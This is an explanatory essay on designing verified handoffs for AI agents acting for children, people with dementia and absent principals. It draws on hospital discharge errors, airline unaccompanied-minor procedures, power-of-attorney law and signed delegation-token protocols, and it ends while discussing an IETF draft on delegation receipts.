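# Verified handoffs when AI agents act for people who cannot supervise them

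## What a handoff is and why a missing supervisor matters

In a handoff, one party passes a person, a thing, a task or a power to another, together with the responsibility for it. Nurses make handoffs at the end of a shift, police officers make them when they book evidence into a store, and airline staff make them when they bring an unaccompanied child to a waiting grandparent. AI systems now make them too. Here, an *agent* is an AI system that takes actions for somebody, in software or by controlling a machine, and the person it acts for is its *principal*. Most principals can check what the agent has done and correct it, but children, adults with impaired judgement and people who are away may be unable to do so, at least in time. If an agent passes one of them, or their property or affairs, to the wrong party, the person with the most to lose will have difficulty catching the mistake.

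A woman with dementia might go to an outpatient clinic for a scan. Her daughter has set up an agent to manage her mother's appointments. The agent books a driverless car for the trip home, tells the clinic when to expect it and messages the daughter to be at the door. When the car pulls up outside the house, the daughter is not there, but a neighbour is. The neighbour opens the car door, says hello and offers an arm, and the woman takes it.

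The daughter may have been held up in traffic and asked the neighbour to step in. Or the neighbour may have seen a confused woman in a car and decided to help, without knowing that the woman needs a tablet at six and should not be alone with the stove. The neighbour may also want the woman's bank card. These cases look much the same to the agent, and the woman may not be able to tell them apart either because she has dementia.

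The woman is the principal here, although her daughter gave the agent all its instructions. If the daughter has legal authority to decide for her mother, she is a *proxy*, a term that also covers parents, guardians and holders of a power of attorney. (Statutes often call the holder of a power of attorney an "agent", so people who act for others are "human agents" below.) The *releasing party* holds responsibility before the handoff, and the *recipient* is meant to hold it afterwards. Either can be a person, an organisation or another agent. *Acceptance* is the recipient's explicit statement that it now holds responsibility, and nobody in the story has made one.

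American health care already treats something close to this as a serious failure. The Joint Commission and National Quality Forum's *Aligning Patient Safety Event Reporting* (2026) lists 28 events that hospitals and clinics should report. One is the release of a patient without decision-making capacity to anyone other than an authorised person or entity. Such a release is reportable whatever the outcome, and so are near misses. One example is a cognitively impaired patient who leaves outpatient testing with no authorised person present. On that reading, the reportable event occurs when the woman leaves the clinic in an empty car, before any neighbour appears.

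It is hard to say how often such things happen. Washington State Department of Health's *Adverse Events Serious Reportable Events Table 2006-2024* lists 44 discharges to the wrong person among 10,732 reported events of all kinds. Eleven of the 44 were in 2024, which is too few to establish a trend, and the category at first covered only infants. A more serious problem is that any such count misses discharges that nobody recognises as wrong.

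### Four things that pass, at different moments

A handoff can transfer physical custody, authority to decide, information and responsibility, and the usual definitions cover some of these better than others. *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017), an alert from the American Joint Commission to the organisations it accredits, is mostly about information. It defines a hand-off as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility" achieved by communicating well. By contrast, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as including transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, as well as splitting up a task.

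In the clinic example, the four can move separately. Information can move first, if the agent forwards the clinic's instructions to the daughter the evening before. Custody moves when a nurse helps the woman into the car, and again when somebody helps her out. Authority doesn't move if the daughter is her mother's proxy, because she has held it throughout. Responsibility should pass to the daughter when she accepts it, but the clinic may think its own responsibility ended when the woman left the building.

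The same separation occurs in real cases. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner investigated the discharge of Mrs A, a woman in her eighties with Alzheimer's disease. Her daughter held an enduring power of attorney but lived overseas. An elderly sister, a friend who also had dementia, and the friend's daughter-in-law helped Mrs A from day to day. A hospital looking for the right person would not have found anyone who both held the power of attorney and helped with her daily care.

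The same applies to property. Suppose an agent looks after a flat for an owner who is travelling, and gives a plumber the door code. The plumber now has custody of the flat for an hour, but he has no authority to approve a new boiler. He also lacks information he needs unless someone has told him about the faulty stopcock.

Most advice on handoffs concentrates on what the two parties tell each other. The Joint Commission says openly that its alert assumes "the hand-off already involves the correct receiver, sender and patient." That assumption is reasonable for two nurses at a bedside, but at the kerb it is uncertain whether the right people are involved.

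### What an ordinary principal does unasked

A passenger of sound mind would have seen at once that the neighbour was not her daughter, refused to get out until someone explained, mentioned the six o'clock tablet, and rung the clinic the next day to complain. Designers of procedures rarely list these contributions because nobody has to arrange or pay for them, and a process can easily come to depend on them without anyone deciding that it should.

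*Local integrated investigation pilot 2*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes what happened when a patient could not check her own details. Mrs E was 93 and had dementia. Her nursing home had taken down her date of birth over the telephone with the wrong month. When she fell, an ambulance call handler recorded that date and misspelt her surname. The member of staff booking her in at the emergency department could find no record of her, asked the ambulance crew to double-check the date, and then asked whether they could check it with her. The crew said they could not because she had dementia. So the hospital created a new patient record with the wrong details, and a nurse put them on a wristband.

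Mrs E went home, fell again the next day and came back with a broken hip. This time the wrong date of birth matched the record that staff had created with it the day before. She went into surgery under the false details, and the pathology department noticed a problem only then, because she had no NHS number (the identifier unique to each patient). Throughout, staff had no access to her earlier medical history. She happened to have no allergy that would have changed her care.

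The hospital's normal check was to ask patients for their name and date of birth, compare the answers with the wristband, and confirm them against the records. If a patient could not answer, staff were to ask a relative or carer, but the escort from the nursing home did not know Mrs E's details. HSIB learned that escorts may be new to the job or may never have met the resident. When nobody could confirm the details, the policy let staff rely on the wristband. HSIB concluded that the safeguards for patients with dementia were weaker than those for patients who can speak for themselves. Staff were in effect comparing a label with the record that had produced it. An agent that checks a booking only against its own earlier entry would have the same fault.

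The three kinds of principal lack different things, and for different lengths of time.

| What a principal would do | Child | Adult with impaired judgement | Absent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the wrong recipient | An infant cannot; an older child knows faces but may not know who has permission | Sometimes | No |
| Object in time | Often, but adults may overrule it | Sometimes, but others may put it down to confusion | Only if someone gets through to them |
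| Supply missing facts | Few, and more with age | Unreliably | Beforehand, or by telephone |
| Complain afterwards | Mostly through a parent | Perhaps not, if they forget | Yes, if there is a record to read |
| How long the gap lasts | Years, narrowing with age | From hours to the rest of a life | Until contact or return |

A person may not recognise even close family. People with Alzheimer's disease often do not recognise familiar faces, according to *Neural evidence for progressive decline of visual face recognition ability*, and some studies find deficits while a person still manages everyday life normally. So the woman in the car may take a neighbour for her daughter, or her daughter for a stranger. Her reaction at the door is weak evidence of who is there, whether or not she seems to recognise the person. Someone else can notice some mistakes for her. In *The Family's Contribution to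 Patient Safety*, a health worker recalls a relative pointing out that her mother, Maria Alice, was wearing a bracelet with another name.

Objecting is harder to replace, and it helps only if the releasing party listens. In *Elderly woman discharged from hospital and put to bed in wrong house*, Sharman (2021) reported that a Welsh ambulance crew drove Elizabeth Mahoney, 89, to a stranger's home. Her son said she knew the house was not hers and tried to tell the crew, but they kept calling her Margaret and put her to bed. An agent could treat any objection from the principal as a reason to stop and check. Some checks would be needless, because a person with dementia may also object when she is taken to her own home, but a needless phone call does less harm than leaving someone in the wrong house.

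Complaints sometimes come from a family other than the patient's. A transfer service in Surrey, British Columbia, brought a confused man in a hospital gown to the house of Sunny Hundal, whose own father was still waiting at the hospital. The man could not speak. Hundal's wife and mother saw the mistake at once because they knew whom they were expecting, and Hundal later took the story to the press. Shen (2025) reported in *Wrong patient sent to Surrey, B.C., home after hospital discharge* that Hundal did not know whether the man's relatives had heard about the mistake.

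In its power of attorney act, the Colorado General Assembly (2009) defined incapacity as an inability to manage property or business affairs, either because of an impairment in taking in information or in making or communicating decisions, or because the person is missing, detained, or outside the United States and unable to return. It makes sense to group impaired and absent people together because neither can step in. But the definition leaves out some people who cannot supervise an agent. Someone on a twelve-hour flight has full legal capacity and still cannot stop a payment that their agent is about to send to the wrong account.

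Impairment can also vary over time. A patient on morphine may be clear-headed by morning, and many people with dementia have better and worse hours. An agent that permanently classifies its principal as unable to supervise will stop asking her questions that she could answer when she is clear-headed. An absent person can review everything on return, but how much that helps depends on whether the agent's actions can still be undone. Tomašev and colleagues argue that irreversible tasks need stricter controls than reversible ones. This matters here because a later review may allow a payment to be recovered, but it will not help a woman who has already spent the night alone and frightened.

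### Four ways to get it wrong

The most obvious error is handing off to the wrong recipient, as Mrs Mahoney's crew and the driver in Surrey both did. The neighbour at the kerb is also the wrong recipient, unless the daughter sent her, in which case the agent's instructions are out of date.

A handoff can also go wrong when it reaches the person named but that person has no authority. Suppose the daughter comes to the car, but a court has since made her brother the guardian and barred her from taking their mother home. Checking her face or identity card would not reveal the problem. The reporting rules once blurred this distinction. The event on the list used to read "infant discharged to the wrong person", and a proposal to the National Quality Forum recommended changing "wrong" to "unauthorized" and widening "infant" to include any minor or any person unable to make decisions. The current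 guidance refers to authority, but the Joint Commission and National Quality Forum exclude releases to companions who present themselves as authorized surrogates, reasoning that staff cannot always verify legal authority. A nurse can at least watch how the patient and companion behave together, while an agent that controls a car door may have much less evidence.

Sometimes there is no recipient. LBC's *Hospital patient on morphine, 83, taken to wrong house* (2023) describes how ambulance staff used a key safe to let Joyce Wright into another patient's house, 40 miles from her own, and left her in bed there. Nobody had told her son she was leaving hospital, and the other patient's relatives found her the next morning. Mrs Mahoney's family, by contrast, knew she was on her way. Her daughter-in-law went to meet her, her son rang after about an hour, and within three hours of the first call he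 knew roughly where she was. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but a recipient who expects someone will notice if they don't arrive.

The address may be out of date. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Trust sent older confused patient to wrong address* describes how an IT problem led hospital transport to take a man with dementia to a former home without his family knowing. The recipient may also refuse to take the person. Kraus (2026), in *Nursing home patient left with no place to go but the streets*, reported that a Tennessee nursing home would not take Johnny Ensley back after he had gone to hospital for tests, and he ended up at the side of a road in his wheelchair.

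The last error is a gap, in which each side thinks the other is responsible. It is the hardest to see because everyone may be behaving reasonably. Some of the emergency nurses interviewed by HSIB said that when neither patient nor escort could confirm the details, they relied on the receptionist, who relied on the ambulance crew. The crew had its details from a call handler working under emergency rules that did not require a name. The ambulance service had assessed and accepted that risk, then passed it to the hospital without the hospital's knowledge. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar in long chains of AI agents, where each may act as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". They propose that when a request is permissible but ambiguous, an agent should challenge whoever gave it the task or ask a human to verify. If the principal cannot supervise, the agent has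 to challenge a proxy instead, and somebody must have arranged beforehand for the proxy to answer.

### The order of a verified handoff

A handoff that can catch these errors without the principal's help has six steps. The agent names the recipient in advance. It verifies that the person who appears is the one named and still has authority. It tells the recipient what they need to know, gets their acceptance, and records who released what to whom and when. If the recipient is absent, unverified or unwilling, the agent uses a *fallback*, which is what the releasing party does instead of completing the handoff.

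The order of these steps matters in places. Verification comes before informing, because a diagnosis or a door code should not go to a stranger. Acceptance comes after informing, because the neighbour cannot meaningfully agree to look after someone whose needs she does not know. Until she or the daughter has agreed, responsibility stays where it was. The fallback comes last, but the agent has to settle it before the woman leaves the clinic. Once the car is outside a house with nobody suitable at the door, few good options remain, and she cannot help choose among them.

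## How airlines hand over a child who flies alone

Airlines deal with a version of the clinic's problem every day. A parent at one airport gives a child to an airline employee, other employees look after her in turn, and the last one gives her to an adult none of them has met. Airlines call her an *unaccompanied minor*. She may be five years old and on her first flight, so staff can't count on her to notice that she is at the wrong gate. The airlines' written procedures include most of the steps of a verified handoff, and some well-documented mistakes show where those steps fail.

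### Delta's procedure from booking to collection

Delta Air Lines, a large American carrier, publishes unusually detailed rules on its page for parents, *Unaccompanied Minor Program*. Delta's escort service is compulsory for children aged 5 to 14 who fly without an adult, and optional from 15 to 17. Children under 5 may not fly alone. The service costs $150 each way, and a parent has to book it by telephone and choose a four-digit PIN.

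Delta's *Unaccompanied Minor (UMNR) Service*, a longer set of rules for travel agents, explains that the PIN protects the contact details on each booking, which cover the adult who will bring the child, the adult who will meet her, and an emergency contact. Anyone who phones to change these details must give the PIN. The adult who meets the child doesn't need it, because staff check that person's identity instead. So a stranger who knows the flight number can't put his own name on the booking just by phoning. But callers who have forgotten the PIN can ask Delta for help, and the protection then depends on how carefully staff question them.

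The adult who brings the child must check her in with a Delta agent rather than online or at a machine. The agent compares the adult's government photo ID with the name on the booking, then records the adult's address and telephone number and the name, address and telephone number of whoever will meet the child. Adults without tickets need a gate pass to get through security, and Delta requires a physical ID, not a digital one, to issue it. The adult then signs a document confirming that the details are correct. The agent gives the child a barcoded wristband, which staff scan at important points of the journey, and puts her boarding cards, forms and passport in an envelope.

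The adult walks the child to the gate and must be there when she boards. A Delta employee takes her onto the plane before the other passengers and introduces her to the flight attendants. The adult must then wait until the plane takes off, because it might return to the gate. During that wait, both the adult and the airline are looking after the child, and the adult leaves only when the handoff can no longer easily be reversed.

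If the child has to change planes, a badged employee meets her flight. When time is short, that employee takes her straight to the next gate and onto the aircraft. Otherwise, the employee takes her to a supervised children's room and hands her and her ticket to a colleague. Another employee later walks her to the plane and introduces her to the new crew. A single connection can therefore add three or four handoffs, all between people who work for the airline or its contractors.

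At the destination, the adult waits at the gate with their own pass. A Delta employee brings the child off the plane, checks the adult's ID against the booking and asks the adult to sign a release form. Delta also calls this an "Acceptance of Responsibility" form, and signing it is a clear example of acceptance. Staff can misjudge whether a face matches a photo, but the check ties the release to a name that the sending adult supplied.

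The procedure does least to pass on information. Delta staff will not give medicine to a child, so a child who can't take her own has to travel some other way. The airline therefore doesn't have to pass on medical instructions, but it turns away some of the children who would need the most care. The clinic's agent can't avoid passing on instructions this way, because the woman with dementia needs her tablet at six no matter who meets her.

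### When a different adult turns up

Suppose the booking names a grandmother, who breaks her ankle on the morning of the flight and sends the child's uncle instead. If she tells the parent in time, the parent can call Delta, give the PIN and replace the grandmother's name with the uncle's. If the uncle just arrives at the airport, he can't add himself to the booking, even with good ID. A Delta representative has to contact the adult who dropped the child off before releasing the child to him.

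An identity document such as the uncle's driving licence may prove who he is, but staff need the call to confirm that somebody sent him. Delta's staff place the call themselves, using a number they took at check-in, so an impostor can't give them a friend's number to call instead. The same rule would work well outside airports. Before accepting a change of recipient, the releasing party should confirm it with the person who made the arrangement, using contact details it already holds.

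At Delta, the person who approves a new recipient is whoever brought the child to the airport, who may not be her parent. A babysitter might recognise the name of the child's uncle and honestly approve him, not knowing that a court has barred him from seeing her. An AI agent could avoid this by recording at the outset who has authority to change the arrangement, and ringing that person instead of whoever happened to be present.

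The person may also not answer, perhaps because she is on a flight herself. Under Delta's rule, the child then stays with airline staff while they keep trying to reach her. The wait would be unpleasant for everyone, but the child is in no danger.

### Why Delta bars the last connection of the day

Delta does not let an unaccompanied child take the last connecting flight of the day, unless the route has only one flight a day. If the last flight is cancelled, there are few ways to reroute the child, according to *When Kids Fly Alone*, a U.S. Department of Transportation booklet for parents. She would be stuck overnight in a city without the parent who sent her or the relative meeting her. If a child is stranded anyway, Delta provides a room, meals and an employee to stay with her.

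The worked examples in Delta's rules for travel agents show that a child may take the day's last flight from an airport where somebody can take her back. A child flying from Seoul to New York may change planes in Detroit or Seattle, but not in Atlanta if the onward flight is the last that day. A child flying from Toronto to Seoul through Detroit may take the day's last flight out of Toronto, because an adult is still waiting at the gate there and can take her home if the airline cancels the flight.

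### What other airlines and regulators require

American Airlines' *Unaccompanied minors* sets the same ages and basic fee. Children of 5 to 7 can take only nonstop flights, and older ones can change planes only at ten named airports, each with a supervised lounge for them. American does not let a child take the last flight of the day from the final connecting city unless there is no other, and it may refuse to carry a child if it expects bad weather to disrupt the trip. It also asks for proof of the child's age, keeps a paper form with her throughout the trip, and checks photo ID before releasing her.

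The two airlines differ on handoffs between companies. Delta allows connections to Air France and KLM, and some trips with Aeromexico. American refuses any itinerary that includes another airline, even one of its partners. Its staff and records therefore cover the whole trip, though the rule may be inconvenient for families. Delta calls the sending adult if someone unexpected comes to collect the child, but American's page for parents does not mention such a call.

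These differences are possible because no federal rule sets a procedure. The U.S. Department of Transportation has no regulations on unaccompanied minors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the department's aviation safety agency, and its *What is the required age that an airline allows a child* refers parents to their airline. Each airline writes its own rules, and the department gives advice. It recommends a nonstop flight if possible, then a flight that stops without a change of planes, then a connection on one airline, and a connection between airlines only as a last resort. It tells whoever is meeting the child to stay reachable by telephone, bring photo ID and not send a substitute at the last minute. It also says airline policies require "a positive hand-off of your child from one employee to the next", which no regulation defines.

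International rules go a little further. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains Annex 9 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The 2025 edition requires states to ensure that airlines do not carry children under 5 without an accompanying person, and that airlines have a programme for unaccompanied minors under their supervision. ICAO only recommends that the accompanying form name the child, a parent or guardian, the person sending the child off and the person collecting the child. The provisions on minors do not require anyone to check the collector's ID or confirm a change of collector.

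One reason may be that the rules began with concerns about crime and security rather than ordinary mistakes, such as an airline employee taking a boy to the wrong gate. The European Civil Aviation Conference's *Proposed Amendments to ICAO Annex 9* (2016) justified them mainly by child trafficking and the movement of foreign fighters. The conference also noted that most airlines trained staff on children, but that the depth of the training and the choice of staff varied.

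The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has guidance on handoffs between airlines. ICAO's *Unaccompanied Minors* (2014) summarises IATA's Recommended Practice 1753, which makes the first airline responsible for delivering the child safely to the next one at the transfer airport, so the child is still the first airline's responsibility while between the two airlines' desks. The practice also calls for proper release to the receiving party and supplies a standard form and tag.

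A similar gap exists at the border, where an airline's general responsibility under Annex 9 for the custody and care of arriving passengers ends once a country admits them. The rule applies to passengers of all ages, and a five-year-old who has cleared immigration may still have to cross a baggage hall to reach her aunt. Airline programmes cover this gap by having staff accompany her. Swissport's *More children flying alone from Swiss airports* describes one such service, in which the contractor's ground staff take children through immigration and customs before handing them to the authorised recipient.

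### Where the procedure has broken

On 21 December 2023, a six-year-old called Casper was due to fly with Spirit Airlines from Philadelphia to Fort Myers in Florida, where his grandmother was waiting. He landed in Orlando, 160 miles away. CNN's *Spirit gate agent no longer working for airline* (2023) reports that Spirit's investigation found that a gate agent in Philadelphia had taken him to the wrong aircraft. The airline said the agent had failed to follow its procedures and no longer worked there.

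The transfer from the gate agent to the cabin crew failed. A crew member who compared Casper's destination with the plane's could have sent him back. The crew of the Fort Myers flight does not seem to have noticed his absence either. His grandmother, Maria Ramos, ran onto the plane to ask where he was, and the flight attendant replied that she had had no children with her, according to Associated Press' *‘Where’s my grandson?’ Spirit Airlines puts 6-year-old boy on wrong flight* (2023). PhillyVoice (2023) reported that somebody told Ramos he had missed his flight, although she had his check-in tag. FOX 35's *Spirit Airlines fires agent responsible for mix-up* noted that his luggage had reached Fort Myers without him. Casper then called Ramos himself and told her that he had landed in Orlando.

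In August 2016, JetBlue mixed up two five-year-old boys who were flying alone from Santiago in the Dominican Republic, one to New York and the other to Boston. Each boarded the other's flight. In New York, staff presented Maribel Martinez with a boy who was not her son Andy. In Boston, staff led Andy to a woman he had never seen and told him he was being reunited with his mother, according to court papers described in the Associated Press article *Mother settles JetBlue lawsuit after son flown to wrong city*. Martinez's lawsuit said JetBlue took three hours to work out what had happened and put her on the phone with Andy. She and JetBlue later settled.

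In this case, staff mixed up the two children before either plane left. The boy who arrived in New York was carrying Andy's passport, and ABC13's *JetBlue puts 5-year-old on wrong plane, sends him to Boston* attributed the mistake to this. When WHDH's *JetBlue apologizes for sending 2 children to wrong destinations* appeared, it was still unknown how the boys had come to have each other's passports. Once they did, anyone who compared a passport with a booking would have found a match, as with Mrs E's wristband.

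A strict check of the recipient would not have helped either. Martinez was the right woman, at the right airport, and her ID would have matched the name on the form. Nobody had established that the boy beside the employee was the boy on the form. A photograph on each child's booking would have let staff at both airports check his face. The recipient can also check the child, as Martinez did immediately, and an agent could ask her to do so before she signs anything.

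Spirit said in its defense that an employee supervised Casper the entire time. JetBlue likewise told Katersky and Tan (2016), in *Mom Panicked After JetBlue Put 5-Year-Old Son on Wrong Flight, Lawyer Says*, that the two boys "were always under the care and supervision of JetBlue crew members". Both statements may well be true. Constant supervision protects a child from wandering off or leaving with a stranger, but it does little to protect a child from an employee who is mistaken about the destination.

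On 30 June 2012, Phoebe Klebahn, aged 10, flew United Airlines from San Francisco to Chicago, where she had about an hour to change planes on her way to a summer camp in Michigan. United had hired an outside company to escort children between flights, but no escort came. Phoebe recalled in NBC Chicago's *United Airlines Strands Unaccompanied Girl, 10, at O'Hare* that staff called for one several times. She missed her connection, and United's staff then took her to a room for unaccompanied children.

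After the transfer at the connection failed, the response to it failed too. CBS News' *Family Furious After Little Girl Gets Lost At O'Hare* quotes her mother's letter of complaint, which says that Phoebe asked three times to phone her parents and staff told her to wait. The letter also says that staff assured Phoebe they would tell the camp, but nobody did. Her parents learned of the problem when the camp phoned to say that she hadn't arrived. They then spent most of an hour on the phone before an employee in Chicago found her. She left on a flight four hours after the one she had missed.

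Phoebe's parents had not known that United used a contractor to escort children. Staff at San Francisco had told her to go only with somebody wearing a United badge, according to her parents' letter, reproduced in CBS San Francisco's *Bay Area Couple Claims United Lost 10-Year-Old After SFO Flight* (2012). If the contractor's escort had worn a different company's badge, Phoebe would have been right to follow her instructions and refuse. A child can help with verification, but only if the adults accurately describe who will meet the child next.

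In all three cases, as in Mrs Mahoney's, someone at the destination who was expecting the traveller raised the alarm. Airlines get this safeguard with almost no extra effort because they require a named person there. An AI agent can get it by telling the recipient when to expect an arrival and who to call if nobody comes.

### Nobody publishes an error rate

There appears to be no public count of children whom airlines have put on the wrong plane or released to the wrong adult. The travel news site Skift reported in its article on the United case that hundreds of thousands of children a year flew alone, about 160,000 of them on Delta, and that the government kept no detailed data. Experts told Skift that mishaps were a small minority of trips. They are probably right, but the rate is hard to estimate more precisely. If an airline of Delta's size made one of these mistakes a year, its rate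 would be one in 160,000. Twenty mistakes would raise the rate to one in 8,000, but newspapers might still report only one or two of them.

Regulators can ask questions after a mistake. The Department of Transportation requested a report from JetBlue about the two boys, according to TravelMole's *Mum to sue JetBlue for flying her son to the wrong airport* (2016). But airlines have nothing like the list of reportable events that covers American hospitals. The known cases are those in which a family was upset enough to go to the press or to court, and a mistake that staff caught at the aircraft door would leave no public record. So the airline procedures are best treated as sensible, widely used designs whose reliability nobody outside the airlines can measure.

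### What an agent could copy, and what needs an adult

Much of the procedure is record-keeping, which software can do. In the clinic example, the agent could take the daughter's name and number before the trip and require a credential from anyone who tries to change them. When the neighbour appears, it could ring the daughter on the number it already has. It could ask the clinic to keep a nurse available until the car is under way, as Delta has a parent wait at the gate. It could also apply the reasoning behind the Toronto flight and book the trip home for, say, an hour before the clinic closes, so that the car could still bring the woman back while staff are there.

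An agent could do some of this better than the airlines did. If somebody scanned Casper's wristband at the aircraft door, the agent could compare his destination with the aircraft's. If the scan was missing, it could alert the crew, the grandmother and the parents at the same time. At Chicago, it could have messaged Phoebe's parents and the camp after ten minutes without an escort, when she still had most of an hour to make her flight. These steps are simple, but the contractor's staff would have to record that they had accepted the child in a system that the agent can read.

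Other parts of the procedure work only because an employee is standing next to the child. The employee can ask a boy his name and who is meeting him, and can notice if he doesn't seem to know the woman who just signed for him. Training matters too, because an employee who is present may still not pay attention, as the handover in Boston showed. American also warns parents that its flight attendants can't watch a child continuously.

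Having an employee with the girl also lets Delta turn the uncle away, because someone will stay with her, find her something to eat and keep calling until the right adult answers. If the clinic's agent turns the neighbour away, the woman is left alone in a parked car, growing more confused and perhaps able to open the door herself. The agent needs a companion in the car or a staffed place to take her before it can safely wait for the daughter's answer.

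## Who may choose the recipient, and how an agent proves its authority

Phoning the daughter about the neighbour helps only if the daughter has the right to decide who meets her mother. An agent therefore needs to know what gives someone the right to choose the recipient, and it has to show the clinic and the car that it is acting on that person's instructions.

### Where a proxy's authority comes from

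Parents normally have authority over a young child because they are her parents, and few of them carry proof. If they separate, a court may let one parent make the decisions, divide the child's time between them, or bar one of them from collecting her. Parental authority also ends when the child becomes an adult. A mother who set up an agent for her severely disabled son when he was 15 may then lose the right to instruct it, unless a court appoints her as his guardian. A guardian has whatever authority the court grants, and the court can revoke it.

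With a power of attorney, by contrast, the person chooses her own proxy while she still can. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model statute from NCCUSL, a body of lawyers whom the American states appoint to draft uniform state laws, and Colorado's act follows it. Under the Act, a power of attorney is *durable*, meaning it survives the signer's loss of capacity, unless the signer specifies otherwise. She can also sign a "springing" power, which takes effect only after a specified event, such as a doctor's finding that she has lost capacity. In a survey of lawyers that informed the Act, 23% said their clients preferred springing powers and 61% said their clients preferred immediate ones. An agent that receives a springing power needs the doctor's finding as well as the document.

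The Act covers property and excludes powers to make health-care decisions, which fall under other state laws. So the daughter may be able to pay for the car and sell her mother's house, but need a separate document to make decisions about her mother's care. The agent therefore should not store a single "authorised" mark against her name. Even for property, the Act lets a proxy make gifts, change who inherits an account, or delegate her authority only if the document expressly allows it. The Act does not mention AI agents, and it is unclear whether setting one up counts as delegation, so a careful lawyer would probably write permission to do so into the document.

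The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, appoints a *representative payee* to receive the money of someone who can't manage it. It does not accept a power of attorney instead. The daughter might therefore control her mother's savings under a power of attorney while her brother, as payee, receives their mother's pension.

Authority can also change without any obvious sign. If a court makes the brother a guardian of their mother's property, the Act leaves the daughter's power in force unless the court limits it, but she becomes accountable to him as well as to her mother. An agent that learns of the appointment still has to find out what the court ordered. When one spouse files for divorce, a power held by the other normally ends. A new power of attorney does not cancel an old one unless it says so, and age alone does not make a power invalid.

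### What a bank may take on trust

Because a bank clerk can't investigate a family before dealing with a proxy, Section 119 of the Act protects anyone who accepts, in good faith, a power of attorney that appears to be notarized. They may treat it as genuine, valid and still in force unless they actually know otherwise, even if someone forged the signature or the proxy is misusing the power. They may ask the proxy to certify facts under penalty of perjury, or ask for a translation or a lawyer's opinion, but they don't have to.

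Section 120 gives the bank seven business days to accept the document or ask for one of these extras, and five more once the extra arrives. If the bank refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept the document and pay the legal costs. Good reasons include an honest belief that the power is invalid, and a report to adult protective services, the agency for vulnerable adults, that the proxy may be abusing the principal. States can limit these penalties to powers written on the Act's standard form.

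The drafters had evidence that refusals were common. In the survey, 63% of lawyers occasionally had difficulty getting others to accept a power of attorney, and another 17% frequently did. When nobody accepts a power, families have to turn to guardianship, which the signer was trying to avoid. But NCCUSL acknowledges that the Act's protection for those who accept a power places the risk of an invalid one on the principal. If a bank honours a forged document in good faith, the woman with dementia may have to recover her money from the forger rather than from the bank.

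States have also changed the model act's wording. Like the model act, the Utah Legislature's *Acceptance of and reliance upon acknowledged power of attorney* (2024) protects people who deal with a proxy "exceeding or improperly exercising" her authority. The equivalent list in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) includes exceeding authority but not exercising it improperly. A bank in Michigan may therefore have less protection when a proxy stays within the powers the document grants but uses them for her own benefit.

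It is unclear how these rules apply when software accepts the document. Under the model Act, an organisation that acts through employees is treated as not knowing about a revocation if the employee handling the transaction doesn't know about it. That rule makes sense for a clerk, but it is less clear whether an organisation "knows" about a revocation when its AI agent handles the transaction and could have read the notice in another department's inbox.

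### How a delegation token works

A power of attorney can show that the daughter may act for her mother, but not that she told this agent to do this errand today. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes information that may influence an agent's decision from permission to act. So when the neighbour says that the daughter sent her, the agent has a reason to check with the daughter, but no new authority.

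A *delegation token* is a digitally signed statement of who authorised an agent, to do what, and until when. The signer signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that statement. The signature does not show that the signer understood the statement or had the right to agree to it.

Many online services already use simpler tokens through a standard called OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account without sharing a password. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that OAuth works poorly when agents pass work to one another, because a chain needs several nested tokens whose contents can't change once issued. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, the next agent tends instead to reuse the first agent's token, which gives it more access than it needs, or to have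 no token, so nobody can trace its authority.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes Human Delegation Provenance, a token that contains a record of its own history. The trip home from the clinic is the easiest example to follow.

On the morning of the scan, the daughter approves the trip and the issuing software creates a token. The header contains the token's number, its expiry time (24 hours after issue by default) and a session identifier that ties it to this task. Another field names the daughter as the person who authorised it. The scope states the purpose in ordinary words, such as "bring my mother home and hand her to me at the door", how sensitive the data are, and whether agents may store them or send them elsewhere. It can also list permitted tools and limit the number of hops (times one agent passes the task to another). The issuer then signs all of this, together with an empty chain,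 to produce the root signature.

1. The daughter's agent adds the first hop, with its own name, the time and a summary such as "book a car". The signature on this hop covers the root signature and the new entry.
2. The car company's agent adds "send a car to the clinic". This signature covers the root signature, the first hop with its signature, and the new entry.
3. The car's own agent adds "take her home and release her to her daughter", and the signature covers everything before it as well.

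If somebody later changes the first hop, its signature no longer matches, and neither do the signatures on the later hops. Before acting, the car checks, in order, the version, the expiry time, the root signature, the numbering of the hops, each hop's signature, the number of hops against the limit, and the session. It stops if any check fails. It needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and a clock, so it can do this in an underground car park with no signal. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes less than two milliseconds.

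The present version has some serious limits. The issuer signs every hop with its own key, so the third signature proves that the issuer recorded an entry about the car, but not that the car's agent made it. A later version is meant to give each agent its own key. Every hop also carries the same scope, so the car's agent receives the same permissions as the daughter's agent. Finally, the protocol leaves it to other software to check whether an agent's actions are within that scope, so a car with a valid token could still open its door to the neighbour.

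There is also no list of cancelled tokens, so if a court removes the daughter's authority at noon, a token issued at nine o'clock stays valid until the next morning unless somebody closes the session. The token names the daughter but has no field for her mother, who appears only if somebody mentions her in the free text.

### Other ways to grant and withdraw permission

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) is stricter about both scope and cancellation. It is an unfinished draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The user signs a receipt that lists allowed and forbidden actions, a time window, and a fingerprint of the instructions from the agent's operator. The receipt goes into an append-only log before the agent starts. If the operator changes those instructions, the fingerprint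 no longer matches and the agent must stop.

Each time an agent passes work on, the next agent must receive strictly fewer permissions, remain bound by every prohibition, and stay within the original time window. If the daughter's agent has permission to read the appointment, book a car and open its door, it could give the car permission to open the door but not to read about the scan. Nelson recommends at most three such delegations, although the draft's rule for creating receipts would allow only two. A later revision, Nelson's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026), requires every session to end within 25 hours.

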